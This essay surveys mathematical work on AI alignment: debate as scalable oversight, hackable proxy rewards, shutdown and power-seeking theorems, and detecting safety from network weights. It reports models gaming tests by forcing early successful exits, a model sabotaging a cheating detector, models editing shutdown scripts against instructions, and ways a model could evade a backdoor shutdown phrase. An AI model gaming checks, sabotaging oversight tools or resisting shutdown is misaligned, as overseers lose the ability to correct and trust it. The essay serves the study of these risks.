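In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei suggested having two AI systems debate a question in front of a human judge, with each rewarded for winning. They hoped refuting a lie would be easier than telling one convincingly, which would let the judge supervise systems that know much more than the judge does.

The debate theorem treats the judge as a polynomial-time program. A judge who reads a single argument can check answers to NP problems. With two optimal debaters, the judge can decide everything in PSPACE, the same class that an ordinary verifier can decide by questioning one untrusted prover. For example, in a formula with 100 variables that alternates between "there exists" and "for all", one debater chooses values for the "there exists" variables and the other for the "for all" variables. After 100 moves, every variable has a value and the judge only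 has to evaluate the formula. If the original statement is true, the first debater can always win. This proof is much simpler than Shamir's proof of the one-prover result because the opponent provides the difficult challenges.

The judge's work is easy, but the honest debater may have to search about 2¹⁰⁰ lines of play to find the right moves. The theorem also assumes that the judge makes no mistakes and that training produces optimal debaters.

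Irving and colleagues ran a small debate experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a network that was given only six pixels of each picture. One debater argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels. The judge chose correctly 88.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% when the six pixels were chosen at random.

Experiments with human debaters exposed a worse problem, which Beth Barnes and Christiano described in 2020. A dishonest debater could give a long argument containing a mistake that neither side could locate. The honest debater might be sure that the conclusion was false but be unable to show the judge where the argument failed.

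In 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras reduced the honest debater's work with doubly efficient debate. Their method applies to questions that a person could answer by following a procedure of T steps, some of which require human judgement. In the simplest protocol, one debater writes out all the steps, the other points to one that is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The honest debater needs only slightly more than T steps of computation, even if its opponent can use exponentially more, and the number of human judgements does not grow with T.

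People do not always give the same answer to the same question, so the theorem also covers random judgements. It uses a number K to limit their effect on the final result. If every judgement's probability shifts by 1%, the final answer's probability may shift by at most K%. The judge needs on the order of K² human answers, because detecting a bias of size 1/K takes about that many samples. This is about 100 answers if K is 10 and a million if K is 1,000.

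The 2023 protocol still requires a procedure that someone can write out. A trained network may recognize a right answer without being able to break its reasoning into checkable steps. In 2025 the same three researchers introduced prover–estimator debate to address this problem and hidden mistakes. The prover divides a claim into smaller claims, and the estimator gives each a probability. The prover then picks one estimate and argues that it is too high or too low, and the process repeats on that smaller claim.

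Suppose a dishonest prover offers an argument with 100 steps, all of them necessary. One step is wrong, but nobody can tell which. The estimator can give each step a 99% chance of being correct, and the prover cannot identify a bad estimate. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 steps hold is only about 37%, so the estimator has cast doubt on the conclusion without finding the mistake.

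An honest prover can fail for the same reason. If all 100 steps are true and an estimator assigns 99% to each, every estimate is off by only one percentage point, yet the estimated probability of the conclusion again falls to 37%. The theorem therefore assumes stability, meaning that small errors in the estimates hardly change the estimate for the conclusion. An argument with several independent lines of support can meet this condition, but a long chain of necessary steps does not. Nobody has shown that the true claims people most need to check have stable arguments.

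Tests with language models have given mixed support for debate. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about a story that the judges could not read. Debate raised the share of questions that human judges answered correctly from 60% to 88%, and the share for model judges from 48% to 76%. In the same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that debate helped when the judge lacked information, but that on other tasks it was not consistently better than asking the judge directly. Most of these experiments gave the debaters text that the judge could not see, which is a different handicap from being less intelligent than the debaters.

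A 2025 proposal from the UK's AI Security Institute, which Irving co-wrote, listed four things a developer relying on debate would have to establish: the system has learned to debate well, debating well makes it mostly honest, it stays honest in use, and the setting tolerates occasional errors. The complexity theorems mainly help with the second. They do not show that training will find the winning strategy, or that a system will behave the same way after training ends.

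Some questions may also be hard to divide into parts that a human can judge. Conitzer, in *Conceptual Research on AI Safety*, compares asking people for feedback on a superintelligent system's decisions to asking a dog whether its family should move to Japan or Turkey. The dog can choose between dinner and the park, but even after the move it won't understand what the alternatives were.

When OpenAI's alignment team recruited Aaronson in 2022, it was most excited about debate. The team wanted to know whether theorems such as IP = PSPACE could show how a weak but trustworthy verifier might get the truth from a powerful, untrustworthy AI. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, a talk from October 2025, Aaronson says the obvious difficulty is that these theorems start from a mathematical statement, and nobody knows how to write "this AI will be nice and will do what I want" as one. He suggests that this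 may be 90% of the problem, but still hopes for progress.

### Proxy rewards

A theorem about wrong rewards needs a definition of "wrong". In 2022 Joar Skalse and three colleagues distinguished the true reward function, which expresses what the designers want, from the proxy that the designers use in training. They called the pair hackable if some change in behaviour raises one and lowers the other.

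Suppose a maintenance robot divides its time between repairs, inspections and standing idle. An hour of each is truly worth 3, 2 and 0 points, respectively, but their proxy scores are 3, 1 and 0. Both sets of scores rank the activities in the same order, so the proxy looks safe.

| Schedule | True reward per hour | Proxy reward per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 30% repairs, 20% inspections, 50% idle | 1.3 | 1.1 |
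| 40% repairs, 60% idle | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Changing from the first schedule to the second raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues proved that almost every proxy reward is hackable, meaning that some change of policy raises the proxy reward while lowering the true one. A policy's expected reward is the sum, over all situations and actions, of each reward multiplied by how often the policy leads to it, so it is a linear function of these frequencies. Two linear functions can always move in opposite directions unless one is constant or they rank all points the same way. When policies may act at random, the frequencies can shift in every direction. A proxy that is unhackable over all such policies must therefore either rank every policy exactly as the true reward does or be constant, and a constant proxy provides no training signal.

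The proof does not depend on the robot's design, so the theorem is as secure as the lower bound for quantum search. Its practical meaning is limited, because it guarantees only that a harmful change exists. In the robot example, a system that maximizes the proxy spends all its time on repairs, which is also the best schedule by the true reward. If the robot can choose only among the three pure schedules, the proxy is unhackable. Skalse and colleagues proved that unhackable proxies exist for any finite set of policies, apart from trivial exceptions.

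Researchers had to run experiments to learn whether optimization leads to harmful changes in practice. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used one network's scores as a stand-in for the true reward and trained other networks to imitate those scores. When they optimized a language model against one of these imitating networks, the model's true score rose at first and then fell. The fall came later when the imitating network was larger. Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues later proposed a definition of reward hacking that is closer to this pattern. Under their definition, the proxy must correlate with the true reward under ordinary behaviour, and hacking occurs only if optimizing the proxy makes the system worse than it was at the start.

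Programmers now encounter the problem in commercial models. Passing tests is a common proxy for a working program, but a model can pass them by making the test software exit early and report success. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that a model which had learned such tricks during training also misbehaved on other tasks. When they asked it to help build a detector for this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. The 2022 theorem does not predict that spread because it concerns rewards and does not address how a network generalizes.

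Theorists have continued to prove negative results, and some now start from the way people use chatbots. Conitzer and 13 colleagues showed in 2026 that an assistant cannot meet three conditions at once:

- It gives the greatest possible help to people with good intentions.
- It does not give the greatest possible help to people with bad intentions.
- Its advice does not depend on who receives it.

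In one example, a person expects a coworker to try to make her unhappy and asks an AI assistant which tactics to look out for. Someone who wants to upset a coworker can send the same request and use the answer as a plan. To avoid helping the second person, the assistant has to be less helpful to the first or find out more about who is asking.

Some language models make up the missing information. Zheng-Xin Yong and Stephen Bach, whose study Conitzer cites, found that models given extra training on harmless mathematics or programming sometimes reasoned themselves into breaking their own safety rules. A model asked for a strategy to steal credit card details from a shop might assume that a security professional wanted to test the shop's defences. Including a small amount of safety reasoning in the training data prevented this.

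### Shutdown and power-seeking

Stuart Russell illustrates the shutdown problem with a robot whose objective is to fetch coffee. The robot cannot fetch coffee if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that.

Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong studied a small mathematical version of the shutdown problem in 2015. An agent acts, learns whether someone has pressed a shutdown button, and acts again. Suppose the agent gets 10 points for coffee and 0 for shutting down, and the chance of a press is 50%. It averages 5 points if it leaves the button alone, but if disabling the button carries a 1-point penalty, it can get 9 by disabling it.

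One remedy is to compensate the agent for what it loses. If a press brings 10 points in compensation, leaving the button alone is worth 10 whether or not it is pressed, and disabling it is still worth 9. But the agent then places no value on the button itself, so it will remove the button if doing so saves even a hundredth of a point of effort. It also has no reason to include one in any machine it builds. Soares and colleagues found no proposal that met all their requirements, and they left the problem open.

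Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed in 2016 that uncertainty about a plan's value can give a robot a reason to keep its off switch. Suppose the plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the robot's owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Going ahead is worth 2 on average. If the owner knows the plan's value and can stop it, waiting for the owner's decision is worth 6 on average. This advantage depends on the owner's judgement. If the owner decides by tossing a coin, waiting is worth only 1, and the robot does better by ignoring the switch. In *Mathematical Foundations of AI Alignment*, Roth teaches this game alongside debate as part of a graduate course that also covers "assumption audits".

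Alexander Turner and colleagues studied how common the incentive to avoid shutdown is. Their 2021 theorem is about optimal policies, which earn the most reward possible. Suppose an agent can either shut down now or continue and then choose among three other outcomes. Four different rewards can be assigned to these four outcomes in 24 ways, and shutdown gets the highest reward in only 6 of them. With 99 other outcomes, shutdown is best in one case out of 100. Turner and colleagues generalized this to environments where one choice leaves more options open than another in a suitably symmetric way. In those environments, the optimal policy for most reward functions keeps its options open. They interpret this as seeking power.

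Critics accept the proof but object to using it to predict what trained networks will do, because training does not pick a reward function at random and no large network is optimal. Turner added in 2022 that reward is a signal that changes the network during training, and the resulting network need not have reward as its objective. It may have learned habits that earned reward in training without maximizing any single objective.

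Later theorems relaxed some of these assumptions. In 2022, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the result to many non-optimal decision procedures. In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár assumed that a trained agent has some goal consistent with its training rewards, and proved that it is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their proof requires the agent to have a goal at all, which Turner disputes. Elliott Thornley has tried dropping a different assumption, that an agent can rank every pair of outcomes. An agent with no preference between a longer and a shorter run has no reason to use resources to secure either, and Thornley and colleagues have trained simple agents to behave this way.

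Language models made it possible to test directly whether AI systems resist shutdown. In 2025 Palisade Research had models work through simple problems and told them that the computer would soon shut down. Some edited the shutdown program so that they could finish, despite an instruction not to interfere. In one setup this happened in as many as 97% of runs. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda then examined a version of the test and found that the resistance disappeared when the prompt stated clearly that shutdown took priority over the task. The theorems explain why a system whose goal is to finish a task would resist shutdown, but not why a clearer instruction would stop it. The experiments are therefore weak evidence that current models have the kind of goal the theorems assume.

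Aaronson discusses a different safeguard, a secret shutdown phrase planted in a network's weights. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues argued in 2022 that cryptography can hide such a backdoor in certain kinds of model so that nobody can find it efficiently. Other researchers have since pointed out technical problems in the paper. Even a perfectly hidden phrase might not be enough, because a model could surround itself with a program that blocks any output resembling a shutdown, or train a successor without the backdoor. Soares and colleagues had already encountered the successor problem in 2015.

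The formal models are still taught. Fields Academy's 2026–27 course *Mathematics for AI Safety* covers power-seeking and corrigibility (a system's willingness to accept correction and shutdown).

### What quantum theorists had that AI theorists lack

In the slides *Reform AI Alignment* (May 2023), Aaronson argued that scientific progress generally needs either data or a clear mathematical theory, because researchers need something outside themselves that can reveal their mistakes. Aaronson added that AI alignment had neither until very recently.

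Bernstein and Vazirani had no quantum computer to test in 1993, but quantum mechanics determined what each step of a computation would do, and rival descriptions of the computer turned out to define the same complexity class. By contrast, no physical law determines what objective a trained network will have, or whether it will have one. A correct proof would settle a disagreement about the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, but theorists who accept Turner's theorem may still disagree about whether an AI system will resist shutdown, because they dispute whether the theorem's model fits the system.

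Conitzer asks whether researchers move "a bit too easily" between theories of abstract superintelligence and today's language models, and whether "agent" is a good abstraction at all. In one of Conitzer's demonstrations, GPT-4 and a DeepSeek model took turns extending the solution to a logic problem by two or three words each, and together produced a correct nine-step proof. The second question is hard because, in cases like this, it is not obvious which system, if any, was the agent that planned the proof.

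Some courses and authors avoid the ambiguity by saying which systems they mean. Stanford's *MS&E338 Aligning Superintelligence* covers future superintelligence, not current systems. *How hard a problem is alignment* argues that several earlier concerns do not apply to language models, and estimates that perhaps 10% to 20% of the needed work is done. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, writing as evhub, considers most current models well aligned but remains very worried about later ones.

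In his 2016 essay, Christiano suggests starting from existing techniques as one way to deal with the lack of an agreed model. Debate suits this approach because its theorems hold for any debaters with the stated abilities, whatever their architecture. The shutdown theorems rest on a stronger assumption, that the system consistently pursues a goal.

Theorists can also study the network itself, since its weights are an explicit mathematical object. Christiano's No-Coincidence Conjecture, for example, concerns networks that turn strings of 2n bits into n numbers. If such a network behaves randomly, all n outputs are negative for a fraction 1/2ⁿ of the 2²ⁿ inputs, which is about a million inputs when n = 20. If this never happened for any input, and there were no reason for it, that would be an astonishing coincidence. Christiano conjectures that for any network where it never happens, a short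 piece of evidence lets an efficient program distinguish the network from a random one with, say, 99% confidence. If "all outputs negative" stands for catastrophic behaviour, the conjecture concerns whether safety can be detected from the weights.

Aaronson is sceptical and expects that a network could avoid the bad outputs for a completely inscrutable reason, but he values the question because it has an answer. Christiano first asked it about random reversible circuits, since some random networks compute almost constant functions, which makes the question meaningless. Aaronson and John Dunbar worked out when it makes sense for very wide networks. The outputs for different inputs become unrelated exactly when the function each artificial neuron applies averages to zero on random Gaussian inputs. The widely used ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, meets this condition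 only if a suitable constant is subtracted from it. Like the work that went into defining BQP, this result is only preparation for the theorems people want.

A narrow, exactly stated property can lead to a usable result sooner. Shortly before ChatGPT appeared, Aaronson devised a way to watermark a language model's text. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word and normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. His scheme instead computes the choice from a secret key, without changing any word's probability. The quality of the text stays the same, but it carries a statistical signal that anyone with the key can detect. OpenAI never deployed the scheme, but Google uses something very similar in Gemini. Translating the text into another language and back removes the signal, and theorists are now trying to define a watermark in the text's ideas rather than its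 wording. One of them is Sam Gunn, who had worked with Aaronson on the hardness of quantum sampling.

Most progress in alignment has nevertheless come from trying things out. After several years, Aaronson has a collection of problems where theory might help, but no systematic programme. He fears that methods supported only by experiments could fail against a superintelligence.

Even people who know the theory well still disagree about how serious that danger is. At a conference in August 2026, Yudkowsky debated Irving, by then chief scientist of a new organization called Resolution. According to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), Yudkowsky thinks that neither today's human institutions nor anything close to them could align a superintelligence, and Irving strongly disagreed.

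A newer reply relies on AI systems that prove theorems. Halberstadt (2026), in *Why I support prosaic alignment*, thinks that theorists are not close to a solution and that current methods will not work on a superintelligence that has repeatedly improved itself. But AI aligned only by those methods proved the Riemann hypothesis without doing much harm, so a later model might also solve alignment. Halberstadt wants theorists to break the problem into concrete mathematical questions for such models. That work is largely done for a question like the No-Coincidence Conjecture, but someone would still have to work out how to state "this AI will do what I want" mathematically before a model could prove it.
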